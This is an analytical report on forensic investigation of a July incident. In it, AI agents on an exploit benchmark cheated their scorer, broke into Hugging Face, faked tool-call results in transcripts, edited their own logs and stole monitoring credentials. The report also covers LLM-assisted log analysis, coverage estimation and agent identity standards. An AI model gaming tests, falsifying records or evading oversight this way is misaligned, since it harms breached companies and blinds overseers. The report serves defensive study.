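| Agents try to replace their target programs through Artifactory, from 9 July | Yes, a way to pass impossible tasks | Yes | Yes, including the Organization 1 account | Yes, but not part of the Hugging Face intrusion |
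| Agents read the message board and refuse to join the attack | No | Some may have received requests | Yes, the board | No |
| Agents running a different model regain control of Artifactory, 19 July | Unknown | None known | Yes, keys and code left by earlier agents | Not on this evidence |

OpenAI treats the attempts to replace target programs as separate because they didn't contribute to the break-in at Hugging Face, which is reasonable for an account of the break-in. But METR counts what appears to be the same project among the group's main ways of cheating, and describes the Hugging Face attack as an offshoot of the wider effort. It seems best to treat the effort to cheat the scorer as the campaign and the Hugging Face intrusion as one operation within it. Defining the objective more broadly, as passing ExploitGym, would also include thousands of agents that never used the message board.

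The agents in the 19 July case found keys and code from the earlier attacks in a part of Artifactory that anyone on the system could read, and used them. The match shows that one group's work helped another, but not that they worked together. An investigator with only the logs could easily get this wrong, because shared keys and code are normally strong evidence of a link.

Shared resources can link agents with opposite aims. OpenAI reports that some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. If they used the group's credentials or acted from the same container, they would look like attackers in Hugging Face's logs, and only their messages or reasoning would show that they were trying to stop the transfer.

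## Using language models as investigators

Telling an agent that was stealing data from one that was trying to stop the theft requires reading what the agents wrote, and in July they wrote more than people could read. If the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR received averaged three million tokens each, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 195,000 hours to read them once, or nearly a century of full-time work. A language model could read them in about ten minutes at 400 million tokens a minute, the highest speed that OpenAI allowed METR. Hugging Face and METR therefore both gave most of the reading to models, though Hugging Face was pleased with the results and METR was worried about them.

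### How people and models divide the work

Models usually do five jobs, in roughly this order:

1. Triage alerts, sorting the few that matter from the everyday noise.
2. Extract the accounts, addresses, file names and credentials that appear in the records.
3. Propose links between events.
4. Write a timeline.
5. Cite the records behind each claim.

People decide which leads to follow and check the most important claims. Cheaper software often goes through a company's logs first, because running a language model over all of them would cost too much.

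Hugging Face used language models to find and analyze the intrusion. A model triages its security alerts, and a group of related alerts revealed the break-in. Analysis agents then worked through the log of more than 17,000 events. They rebuilt the timeline, extracted indicators, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days. That is plausible, since one person spending 30 seconds on each event would need about 140 hours.

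Hugging Face hasn't published an error rate for its agents. No analysis could find what the logs didn't contain, such as who was behind the attack. On 20 July, a day before OpenAI named itself, Forlini (2026) interviewed Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, for *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. Delangue believed the company had caught the attack "before the initiating humans were put in the loop", but no human attacker was waiting to take over. He had filled the gap in the evidence with the usual story of a break-in, and language models make the same kind of mistake.

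### When the model won't read the evidence

Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, which run on their providers' servers. Its requests included large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked them. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that is open-weight, meaning anybody can download and run it. The team ran GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines, so the attacker's data and the credentials in it never left the company.

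A few weeks later, OpenAI's filters for hacking-related content similarly hindered METR's work inside OpenAI's own offices, until the company let METR use GPT-5.6 Sol without them. METR calls this unfiltered access crucial to its work.

Defenders complain mostly about lost time. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* points out that every refusal forces an analyst to do the work by hand during an emergency. Delangue also worries that a provider might flag a responder's account. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Hugging Face has a stake in the argument because its business depends on open models, though that doesn't make Delangue's complaint wrong.

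The argument for the filters is that a provider can't tell who is asking. The attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign told Claude they were doing defensive testing, and the attacker whose server OALABS examined told a similar lie. A filter that made exceptions for anyone claiming to be a defender would have let both through. Providers were also under political pressure. According to Forlini, the US government blocked the distribution of two Anthropic models in June after reports of a way around one model's cyber safeguards. Hugging Face itself says its experience isn't an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

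The July incident is also weaker evidence than it looks for the claim that attackers operate without such limits, because OpenAI had turned off GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber filters for the ExploitGym test. METR didn't investigate what the filters would have done, but thinks they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

One compromise is to vet users instead of their prompts. OpenAI had set up a program for verified defenders before July. Diana Kelley, Noma Security's security chief, therefore seems to be wrong, or at least too broad, when she says in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that no leading provider offers incident responders a verified way around the filters. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* still forbids verified users from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, or running destructive or unauthorized tests. It also commits $10 million in API credits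 to teams that find and fix software flaws, but not to incident response.

*OpenAI's TAC Unlocks Cyber-Defensive AI for Verified Users* describes GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an OpenAI model that refuses less often and can help verified users take apart malware samples. WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary* reports that Anthropic also has a verification program and approves some applicants within one business day.

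That would still have been slow for Hugging Face. The agents got in on a Saturday, so a company that applied that day might have had its answer on Monday, the day Hugging Face cut the agents off. WWT sensibly advises companies to get verified before they need it. It also says that command-and-control, the channel intruders use to direct hacked machines, remains blocked for everyone. Hugging Face's evidence was full of such material, and it isn't clear whether a verified responder could have submitted it.

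Privacy is another difficulty. OpenAI restricts the use of GPT-5.4-Cyber by customers whose data it has agreed not to keep, because it wants to see what users intend. A responder might therefore have to give live credentials to a company that stores them. Preparing an in-house model seems worthwhile even if a company has verified access, and Hugging Face recommends choosing and testing one before an incident.

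### What METR got for $400,000

METR used about $400,000 in free API credits from OpenAI over six days, or roughly $300 per transcript. Much of the work consisted of twelve sweeps. In each, GPT-5.6 Sol searched every part of every transcript for one kind of behavior, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to delete messages. It listed the relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the top-rated entries and a random selection of others, went back to the transcripts for context, and wrote a report.

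The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself too much for METR to read fully. For example, METR did not have time to absorb much of what the sweeps found about joint projects and team structures.

METR caught several kinds of error:

- **Missed data:** an agent left a large amount of data out of an early draft chart, and METR didn't notice for some time.
- **Invented findings:** an agent reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist.
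- **False hits:** a sweep for agents that considered alerting humans returned ten examples, of which METR counts only three to six as real.
- **Missed behavior:** an early sweep for deception failed to notice that agents had faked the output of commands. A later sweep found this in 96 transcripts but missed several cases, including one involving the agent that had started the message board.

Results also depended heavily on definitions. One sweep found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. Investigators should report such figures with the instructions that produced them.

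The summaries could also be too charitable. When an agent disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as network diagnostics, the analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR had a second analysis agent review the case. It suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board, who were also intruders, had approved the change. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol was often biased toward whichever agent it was reading about. This is a particular problem for questions of motive, where investigators rely most on summaries.

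METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to investigate the attacking agents, some of which had run on the same model. METR did not see the model lie in its analysis but isn't confident it would have noticed. It also worries that reading about agents working together against the rules could prompt the model to do the same.

A second reviewer based on the same model gives little protection, as the case of the disguised code change shows. A better check would be to have another company's model analyze a sample of the same transcripts and to look closely at the disagreements, although a company may be unwilling to share such transcripts with outsiders. METR thinks a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But nobody had enough time, and METR thinks an investigation of this size would have been completely infeasible without AI.

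### Plausible stories that couldn't have happened

When a language model reconstructs an attack from logs, its typical mistake is to produce a chain of events that reads well but couldn't have happened. Language models learn to continue text in a likely way, and published accounts of attacks tend to follow a pattern in which the intruder breaks in, steals a password and moves to another machine. If the record of the password theft is missing, a theft is still the most likely next event, so the model can describe one anyway, without checking that the program involved had permission to read the password. *HunterAgent* describes an impossible sequence in which a malicious program starts running before its parent program has finished writing it to disk.

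Requiring the model to cite records makes such mistakes easier to catch, but somebody or something has to check the citations. Take the invented server from the discussion of provenance graphs, where a worker process reads a dataset and starts a shell. The log has eight records, and a model might make these claims about them:

| Claim | Records cited | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| The worker read the dataset, then started the shell | 4 (10:00:10) and 5 (10:00:11) | Correct: both records name the same worker, and the order is right |
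| The worker copied the stolen token into the report file | 6 (10:00:12) and 3 (10:00:05) | Impossible: the worker wrote the report seven seconds before the shell read the token |
| The shell sent the token to address B | 6 (10:00:12) and 7 (10:00:14) | Possible, but neither record shows what the shell sent |
| The intruder then deleted the dataset | 9 | Invented: there is no record 9 |

The claim about the report file cites two real records, so a reader who checked only that the records existed would accept it. A program can compare the times and process identifiers and reject the claim. The claim about address B should go into the account as an inference. These checks would not reveal an event the model left out, which is how METR's draft chart went wrong.

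*HunterAgent* automates this kind of checking. A language model proposes the missing steps in an attack, and ordinary software decides what to do with them:

1. It rejects any step with an impossible value, such as a network port above 65,535.
2. It searches the surviving records for matching identifiers, such as the same file number, or the same addresses and ports at about the same time. A step with a match counts as verified.
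3. It gives each unverified step a cost, which is higher if the step is unlike known attack techniques or follows its cause after an unusually long delay. It rules out any step that comes before its cause.
4. It drops a path if the total cost exceeds a limit, and reports insufficient evidence if no path survives.

The researchers set the limit by removing single steps from records of harmless activity and measuring how much effort the system needed to restore them. They then tested the system on data from 40 staged attacks, with 30% of the logs suppressed. All four systems below used the language model GPT-4o.

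| System | Share of reported links that were correct | Share of real links found | Paths containing an impossible step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with one prompt | 12.4% | 34.6% | 92.3% |
| Agent with search tools | 46.2% | 78.4% | 61.5% |
| *HunterAgent*, with the model criticizing its own links | 64.8% | 76.1% | 28.6% |
| *HunterAgent*, with software matching links to records | 91.3% | 82.7% | 6.4% |

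The bottom two rows are the most informative because their systems differ only in how they check a link against the records. When the model reviewed its own work, more than a quarter of its paths still contained an impossible step. The agent in the second row could run the same searches as the checking software, but it chose when to run them.

The last column favors *HunterAgent* somewhat, since its software rejects many of the steps that the measure counts as impossible. But two analysts who didn't know which system had produced each path mostly agreed with the automated scores. A more serious limitation is that a possible step can still be false. About 9% of *HunterAgent*'s reported links were wrong, and the attacks in this dataset averaged 11 steps. If errors were independent, only about 37% of 11-step chains would be entirely correct.

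The system's most useful feature may be that it stops when it lacks evidence. On a different dataset with 70% of the logs suppressed, it found only 27% of the real links, but it reported insufficient evidence in 96% of investigations. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models probably fabricate less without checks, but they still draw false links.

### Tests with known answers

*CyberClear* (Chen, Huo and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 450 attacks. The system under test receives the defender's logs with no hint of what happened. It has to produce a provenance graph and a timeline, with the attack technique and supporting evidence for each step.

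In their example, a Python program started a shell, and the shell started two other commands. A group of agents based on GPT-5.6 Terra, a recent OpenAI model, identified all of these processes but linked them incorrectly. The agents concluded that the Python program had started one of the commands directly and that this command had led to the other. The log recorded what had started each process, so a simple check would have caught the mistake.

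The scores show the same weakness on a larger scale. Chen and colleagues tested eleven agent systems with three language models. Another model, GLM-5.2, scored each answer from 0 to 1 by comparing it with a reference answer.

| What the judge compared | Best score |
|---|---|
| Individual attack steps | 0.89 |
| The set of steps, in any order | 0.77 |
| The overall story | 0.73 |
| The order of the steps and which caused which | 0.65 |
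| Entities, links and their details | 0.61 |

The systems were better at recognizing what happened than at working out the order and causes of events, where the lowest score was 0.24. Most of the best scores came from the researchers' own system, CyberProvenance, which reruns the proposed steps in an isolated lab to see whether they work. This can expose an impossible step, but a step that works in the lab may never have happened in the real attack.

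These scores are a rough guide at best. Security experts reviewed the reference answers, but Claude Opus 4.8 wrote them, so the scores partly measure how well language models agree with one another. Of the 450 cases, 318 contain only one attack step, and only ten count as hard. The logs in a typical case run to hundreds of thousands of characters, far less than one long transcript from July. Chen and colleagues list only one other benchmark that tests reconstructing attacks from logs, the 69-case DiagChain-Bench, so there is little else to compare the results with.

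ProvAgent, the system built by Yan and colleagues, imitates a team of human investigators. A small neural network screens the logs first and passes its alerts to four language-model agents:

- The Analyst compares each suspicious item with the normal behavior of similar programs.
- The Investigator looks at whatever the confirmed items touched and brings back new leads.
- The Leader tries to assemble the whole attack and sends the others to look for missing steps.
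- The Reporter writes up the result.

Yan and colleagues tested the team on five attacks from DARPA's 2018 exercise, which had 49 known indicators in total. Screening alone found 14. The agents raised this to 33 with DeepSeek-V3.2 and to 40 with GPT-5.2. The paper's headline increase of 160.7% uses the average of the two. Nearly all of the difference between the models came from a single attack, where DeepSeek-V3.2 found 9 of the 17 indicators and GPT-5.2 found 16. The comparison doesn't include the number of false indicators that remained in the final reports.

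In another experiment, the researchers removed the Analyst's examples of normal behavior, and it began to treat ordinary oddities as attacks. Each supposed attack gave the Investigator more leads, which the Analyst also accepted, and the investigation continued until it ran out of computing resources. Real logs always contain odd events, and an agent that sees only suspicious material cannot learn how common they are.

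ProvAgent's advertised cost of $0.06 a day is the lowest figure the researchers obtained. With GPT-5.2, the cost was about $3 a day on one of the two datasets. That is still far less than METR's bill, mainly because the language models received so little of the data. For three days of logs, they received about 2.1 million tokens of input, fewer than many single transcripts from July contain.

ProvAgent also treats all of a day's alerts as one campaign and investigates each day separately. It would have split the five-day July intrusion into five cases, and added any unrelated break-in to the case for that day. It would probably also have discarded many of the July agents' dead ends, because the Leader dismisses findings that fit no attack sequence as false alarms.

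## Measuring what is missing and detecting altered records

An account of a campaign can fit all the evidence an investigator has and still be wrong, because that evidence may be a small part of the whole. METR kept seeing "PHASEONE" in the July agents' messages and took it for a phase of one of the agents' joint projects, which fit the messages. METR learned that it was an agent's name only after OpenAI supplied about a thousand more transcripts. The name usually belonged to the coordinator, which had sent out hundreds of assignments.

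A large number of recovered records doesn't rule out this kind of mistake. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, but nobody knows how many the agents took, so investigators can't directly calculate coverage, the share of actions recovered. They can still estimate it if two systems separately recorded the same activity.

### Looking for the author of each message

The investigator draws a random sample of entries from one record and looks for each in a second record. The share found is an estimate of the second record's coverage.

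METR had two suitable records, the messages from Artifactory's storage and the transcripts of the agents' runs. An agent or its script had posted each message, so a complete set of transcripts should contain the action behind every one. METR drew 100 messages at random, excluding pieces of files, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for each message's author. It ran this test twice because the evidence arrived in three rounds.

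| Visit to OpenAI | Transcripts available | How OpenAI chose them | Messages traced to an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Known signs of the intrusion | Not tested |
| 5–6 August | The same set of about 285 | Known signs of the intrusion | 3 of 15 about the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Mostly by any mention of the main message board | 99 of 100 on any subject |

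In the first test, 15 of the 100 messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the search identified the writers of only three. With so few messages, the exact 95% interval for coverage runs from about 4% to 48%. This suggested that most of the attack was missing from the transcripts, but the interval was too wide to show how much.

OpenAI then searched for the same 15 messages more thoroughly and found six of them. A failed search looks the same as a missing transcript, so a careless search makes coverage seem lower than it is. OpenAI also repeated the test with 2,000 random messages. About 300 were clearly about the attack, and it traced 25% of those to the set. It estimated the true figure at roughly 30% after allowing for authors the search had missed. On 12 August it sent METR this result and an invitation to return and work with a larger set.

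### What 99 out of 100 means

With the larger set, the search found an author for 99 of the 100 messages. The lower end of the exact 95% interval is the coverage p at which a result this good would happen only 2.5% of the time:

p¹⁰⁰ + 100p⁹⁹(1 − p) = 0.025

This gives p ≈ 0.946 as the lower end of the interval. The corresponding calculation for the upper end gives 99.97%. METR concludes that the agents in its set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the relevant activity on the board, which is slightly stronger than this sample alone supports.

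Having an agent's transcript doesn't mean having everything the agent did. The search found the exact action that posted the message in only 93 cases. Three messages appeared between half an hour and three and a half hours after their author's transcript ended. Two more came from an agent whose transcript had lost that period to a container reset. (METR's text counts six messages with an author but no action, while its table lists seven, so the table adds up to 101.)

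METR therefore puts its coverage of the agents' activity on the board lower, at a bit over 90%. The exact interval for 93 of 100 is about 86% to 97%. As a separate check, METR used the timing of resets to estimate that the resets had erased 3 to 4% of the activity, which roughly agrees with the tracing. Outsiders can't fully assess that estimate, because the calculation first gave 7.5% and OpenAI redacted the reasons for lowering it.

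The test also gives more weight to agents that posted more messages. Suppose 60 agents, or 5% of the total, were missing from the set and had posted only five messages each. They would account for 300 of the board's roughly 63,000 messages. A random sample of 100 messages would include none of theirs about 62% of the time, so an investigator could miss all 60 agents and still get a perfect score.

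Some matches may also be wrong. METR told its AI agent to try again with creative methods whenever a search failed, which could encourage it to accept a doubtful match. The 93 exact matches are fairly reliable because the agent could point to the action that posted each message. For the others, a useful control would be to mix in messages from agents known to be outside the set and count how many the search still matched to an author.

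### What a search for known signs leaves out

OpenAI built the set of about 285 transcripts by searching for terms connected with the intrusion, such as Hugging Face's domain, its internal systems and the container on Modal. This is a sensible way to find an attack quickly, but it produces selection bias because agents that resembled the ones OpenAI already knew about were more likely to be included.

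About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board joined the attack. If a search for signs of intrusion found 40% of the attackers and 5% of the others, it would return 280 attackers and 25 others. Attackers would make up 92% of that set, although they are only 58% of all agents on the board. Reading the set more carefully would not correct this. An investigator would probably also misunderstand how the attack began, because the set would be missing most of the agents that worked on the earlier cheating projects without touching Hugging Face.

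For the larger set, OpenAI searched for the name of the main message board, regardless of what the agent had done there. This makes the set a much better basis for describing the board's users. It also made the tracing test easier to pass, because an agent that posted on the board would normally have the board's name in its transcript. The 99% result is good evidence that OpenAI did not leave out many transcripts from agents that posted there, but it is not evidence about agents that attacked Hugging Face without using the board.

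METR found that agents also passed material through outside services and Hugging Face datasets, though its scans suggest that this was a small minority of the communication. A stricter check would be to read a random sample of the runs that never mentioned the board. If there were 49,000 such runs and a sample of 300 contained no attacks, up to about 490 of the 49,000 could still plausibly contain one. Lowering that limit below 50 would take a sample of about 3,000 runs, again with no attacks.

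### Estimating the total from the overlap

Biologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake catch some, mark them, release them and later catch another batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch indicates how much of the population they caught the first time. This method, called capture-recapture, also works with two logs. If one contains n₁ of an intruder's actions, the other contains n₂, and m appear in both, the estimated total is

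N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose a company's log has 60 of the campaign's actions, its cloud provider's log has 50, and 30 are in both. The provider recorded half of the actions that the company recorded. If it also recorded half of the actions that the company missed, its 50 actions are half of the total, so the total is about 100. The two logs together contain 80 different actions (60 + 50 − 30), so coverage is about 80%. With numbers this small, the total could plausibly be from about 84 to 115, and the coverage from 70% to 95%.

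The method assumes that the logs are independent, meaning that an action's chance of appearing in one doesn't depend on whether it appears in the other. Security logs often violate this assumption because they miss the same actions. If the intruder took another 40 actions on a machine that neither log covers, the estimate stays at 100, but the true total is 140 and coverage is only 57%.

The formula can also overestimate the total. If the logs mostly cover different machines and share only 10 actions, it gives a total of 300. The estimate also rises, from 100 to 150, if the investigator fails to recognize 10 of the 30 matching entries.

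The formula can easily mislead, as METR's two overlapping sets of transcripts show. One set had about 285 transcripts and the other had 1,196. Together they contained about 1,300 distinct transcripts, so roughly 180 must have been in both, and the formula gives a total of about 1,900. That is 600 more than the two sets contained, but the difference is not a reliable count of missing transcripts. Some agents in the smaller set had probably never used the board and had no reason to be in the larger one, which biases the estimate upward. OpenAI had also used the board's name as one of the terms for building the smaller set, which biases the estimate downward.

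A third log can expose such problems. Suppose it contains 40 actions, and the company's and provider's logs each contain 20 of them. If those two logs were independent, about 10 of the 40 would appear in both. If 18 appear in both, the two logs tend to record the same actions, so the original estimate of the total is too low.

### Did agents alter the transcripts?

Coverage is of limited use if the records are false. METR found that at least 96 of its transcripts, about 7%, contained altered records of tool calls, which misstated the command that had run or its result. All the cases it found were small tests and easy to spot. In one, the recorded command should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but the recorded result was "SPOOFTEST" and there was no pause.

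The 7% is a share of transcripts, and the share of records that were altered could be much smaller. If every transcript had records of 5,000 tool calls, and five of those records were altered in each of the 96 transcripts, less than 0.01% of all the records would be false. METR can't rule out subtler alterations, but it argues that agents able to alter records without leaving a trace would probably have left some half-successful attempts too, and it found none. That argument is reasonable if METR's search would have recognized such attempts.

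OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of tool use affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. On a plain reading, the two reports conflict. METR's transcripts came from OpenAI and contained false entries, and METR guesses that a grader checking for cheating would have read transcripts like these. But there are ways for both to be right:

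- OpenAI's graders and monitors may read a different log from the one that METR received.
- OpenAI may mean that no agent changed an entry after the system had written it. METR found no successful case of that either, since the entries it describes were already false when the system wrote them.
- OpenAI may not have counted the cases that METR found among the attempts it observed. This is less likely, because OpenAI read drafts of METR's report before publication.

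If OpenAI meant only that nobody changed existing entries, its statement is less reassuring than it sounds, because an unchanged entry can still contain a false result that misleads the monitor reading it.

OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing a comparison for the 96 transcripts. For each altered tool call, the comparison would need the entry METR saw, the entry in the log OpenAI's monitors read, and a record of the command that ran, made outside the agent's machine. If the monitors' log matches the outside record, OpenAI's statement is correct as written. If it contains the same false entry METR saw, the statement is true only in the narrow sense. The outside record may not exist for July, since OpenAI lists more sensors on its host machines among the improvements it made afterward.

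METR and OpenAI both found that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and showed little interest in fooling people. Such agents would mainly want to falsify the record of how they obtained their flags, so they are less likely to have written false entries about the attack on Hugging Face.

### Records the agent can't reach

The July agents could access some logs of their own actions inside their containers, and they often edited these logs. The edits didn't affect METR's transcripts because a separate system had recorded them. An investigator with only a container's disk would have had to work from the edited logs.

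Many ordinary agents keep their only detailed record within their own reach. OpenClaw, the personal assistant that Gruber and Hilgert studied, stores its transcripts in the user's home folder on the same machine where it runs commands. Running the agent again wouldn't restore a deleted transcript, but investigators can still compare what remains with network, cloud or service logs kept elsewhere. (Signed and append-only logs make changes easier to detect, but somebody has to set them up before the incident.)

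Agents can also gain the ability to alter a record partway through a campaign. METR saw agents try to edit or delete messages on the board but never saw one succeed. However, OpenAI copied the board's contents only on 20 July, and its chronology says agents gained administrator access to Artifactory on 13 July and again on 19 July. METR had no transcripts from the later break-in. On 19 July agents also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report any tampering with that tool, but investigators should check its records from then on against another source.

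An investigator could find deleted messages by running the tracing test in reverse. They would pick messages that appear as posted in one agent's transcript and as read in another's, then look for them on the board. If one is missing, somebody probably deleted it. The second transcript is needed because the transcripts also contain messages that agents tried and failed to post.

### Attempts, decoys and real effects

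Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as saying that the successful path was hidden among thousands of failed ones. Hugging Face doesn't describe the "decoy activity" that its analysis agents separated from real damage.

The agents may not have used many decoys, since they showed little interest in fooling people. A defender who mistakes hundreds of agents for one intruder could easily see a diversion when one agent pursues a hopeless idea while another breaks in. When an action's purpose is unknown, "failed attempt" is a safer label than "decoy" because it requires evidence only of the action's result, not its purpose.

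The agents' own reports of success are weak evidence that an attempt worked. METR counted 351 messages that looked like automatic signals of the scorer reading an agent's flag, but it expects most were false alarms because agents often set off the signal themselves by accident. It is better to ask what the target's records should contain if the attempt had worked.

| Attempt in July | Evidence that it worked would be | What investigators found |
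|---|---|---|
| Creating Hugging Face accounts | New accounts in Hugging Face's records | OpenAI told METR it had seen no success |
| Substituting a modified target program in Artifactory | Another machine fetching and running it | The program was in place, but OpenAI found no sign that any machine had fetched it |
| Changing Hugging Face's private code | A merged change or a new release | Automated tests ran the agent's code, but nobody merged or released it |

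Two of these attempts partly worked, so labeling them simply as successes or failures would mislead. The code change did no lasting damage to the software, but the agent did get its own code to run. Hugging Face separately checked its published packages and container images and found them clean. This is stronger evidence than OpenAI's statement that nobody released the change, because Hugging Face could examine the software itself.

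The reliability of a "no sign" finding depends on how complete the records are. If OpenAI's records include 90% of the occasions when a machine fetched a program, there is a 10% chance that a single fetch of the modified program is missing. The chance that three separate fetches are all missing is only 0.1% if the gaps are random. But if the three machines sent their logs to the same failed server, the chance of missing all three could be as high as the chance of missing one.

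## Identifiers and signed records built in before an incident

METR had to search about 1,300 transcripts to find out which runs had written 100 messages. If every run had used its own login for Artifactory, METR could have traced most of the messages to their runs using the server's log. Companies can record which run did what as the work happens, but only if they set up the identifiers beforehand.

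### One request through five systems

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) is a draft proposal for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Three companies' agents handled the request, and the user can't tell which one went wrong.

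Suppose Maria asks her employer's AI agent to book a flight. The agent has a sub-agent compare fares. The sub-agent calls a cloud function, which books and pays through the airline's API.

| Step | Identifiers created | Identifiers passed on | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria asks for a flight | Login session, trace ID | Her user name, the trace ID | Her exact words, unless her employer stores prompts |
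| The assistant plans the work | Run ID | Trace ID, a token naming Maria and the assistant | The run ID, if it stays in the assistant's own files |
| The sub-agent compares fares | Its own run ID | Trace ID, a token that adds the sub-agent | The sub-agent's name, if it borrows the assistant's token |
| The cloud function pays | Request number | The employer's API key for the airline | The trace ID and both agents' names |
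| The airline issues the ticket | The airline's request number | That number, in the reply | Nothing more, if the function logs the reply |

Most of the chain is lost when the request leaves the company, because the airline's log contains only the employer's key. The company can easily fix this without the airline's help by having the function log the airline's request number beside the trace ID. Anyone who later has both logs can then join them. Amazon's cloud already returns a request number with each API response and records it in CloudTrail.

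Agent software often creates useful identifiers that never leave the machine. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw gives each long-running conversation a readable name and a unique session ID, and assigns a run ID to each exchange within it. An outside service, such as an airline, would see these only if OpenClaw sent them.

### Passing a trace ID along

W3C Trace Context, a web standard since 2020, defines a line of text that programs send with each web request:

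`00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

The parts are, in order, a version number, the trace ID, the ID of the step that sent the request, and a flag for whether the sender may have recorded that step. Each service keeps the trace ID, creates an ID for its own step, and sends that ID as the third part when it calls the next service. Every recorded step therefore points to the one that caused it, so an investigator can rebuild the whole tree of steps without comparing clocks.

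Companies often record only a sample of their traces to save money. If a company keeps a random 1%, there is a 99% chance that it has no trace of any particular theft.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting telemetry, has added standard names for agents' steps, such as calling another agent or running a tool. The conventions include fields that identify the agent, the conversation and the tool call. Storing the text of prompts is optional. In 2025 the project still labelled these conventions as in development.

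Trace Context has no field for who is acting or for whom. Kühlewind and Birkholz would add both, along with the chain of delegation and the permissions in force. They would also log every change in permissions, so an investigator could work out what an agent was allowed to do at any moment. In their sample records, an agent creates a calendar event at 10:00, but the user doesn't approve the change from read-only to write access until 10:02, in the same trace. This order is presumably an accident of the examples, but in a real log it would be worth checking whether the agent had acted without permission.

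Trace IDs are unsigned, so any program can copy one. A matching ID is strong evidence only if the programs that passed it along were working as intended.

### Proving which program is acting

SPIFFE, an open standard, gives each workload (a running program, such as a service or an agent) a name like `spiffe://employer.example/travel/assistant`. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, recommend this approach for agents. It works in four steps:

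1. When the program starts, a provisioning service checks evidence about it, such as which machine it runs on and what software it contains.
2. If the evidence satisfies the company's rules, the service issues a credential that ties the program's name to a cryptographic key and soon expires.
3. The program uses the key to prove its name to the services it calls.
4. It gets a new credential before the old one runs out.

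Anyone with a copy of an ordinary API key can use it, but a credential tied to a cryptographic key is useless without that key, so posting the credential on a message board wouldn't help other agents. SPIFFE also has a simpler token that isn't tied to a key in this way and is protected mainly by its short lifetime.

Short credential lifetimes help investigators too. If a credential lasts an hour, whoever misused it must have obtained it within that hour, so investigators have a much shorter period to search for the theft. In the intrusion Sysdig recorded in May, about 62 minutes passed between the theft of the Amazon keys and their first use. Hour-long credentials would have expired by then, though the intruder might have used them sooner if they had known about the limit.

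A workload's name can still be too broad. If 1,000 copies of the assistant share one SPIFFE name, the log shows that an assistant read a file but not which copy did. Kasselman and colleagues require each agent to have exactly one identifier that stays the same for as long as that identity exists. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) leaves open whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last for only one task. Investigators would want both a fixed name, to find everything the assistant has done, and a run ID, to separate its jobs.

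### Naming the user and the agent together

OAuth is the system that lets people give an app limited access to an account without handing over their password. Under its token exchange standard, which the IETF published in 2020, a program can trade the token it received for a new one that suits the next service. The sub-agent's token for the payment function might contain:

```
{
  "sub": "maria",
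  "aud": "payment-function",
  "act": {
    "sub": "fare-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
  }
}
```

The top line identifies the person, Maria, and "aud" identifies the service that should accept the token. The outer "act" identifies the agent now acting, the fare agent, and the inner "act" identifies the assistant that delegated the work to it. Services authorize a request based on Maria and the fare agent and treat the assistant's name as information only, though that name may be the most useful part for an investigator.

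The standard also permits impersonation, where the new token names only Maria. The function would then log that Maria had paid, without recording either agent.

Within one company, a service can exchange the token again for a transaction token. The new token has a unique transaction number and can include details such as the amount, so someone who finds it in a log can't use it to pay a different sum. Kasselman and colleagues also describe a way to get a token from another company's login system by presenting proof from one's own login system.

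Tokens that cross company boundaries are the least settled part. Sweeney (2026), an engineer replying to the IETF audit proposal, asked for guidance on what happens to the chain when one step uses cookies or API keys instead of OAuth. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, propose combining several OAuth extensions to carry delegation through many steps, with evidence that the user consented. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Org Agent Delegation*, discusses delegation between organizations but deliberately recommends no mechanism.

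A signed approval can show that Maria clicked "allow", but not that she knew what she was agreeing to. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that agents that ask for approval too often teach people to click "allow" without thinking.

### Which standards are finished

| Mechanism | Status |
|---|---|
| W3C Trace Context | Standard since 2020 |
| OpenTelemetry's agent conventions | In development in 2025 |
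| SPIFFE | Already in wide use |
| WIMSE, the IETF's work on workload identity | Drafts |
| OAuth token exchange | Standard since 2020 |
| Transaction tokens and cross-company chaining | Drafts in September 2026 |
| Rules for agents' logins, by Kasselman and colleagues | Adopted by the IETF's WIMSE group by September 2026 |
| Audit records, by Kühlewind and Birkholz | Individual proposal in September 2026 |
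| NIST's project on agent identity | Collecting comments in November 2026 |

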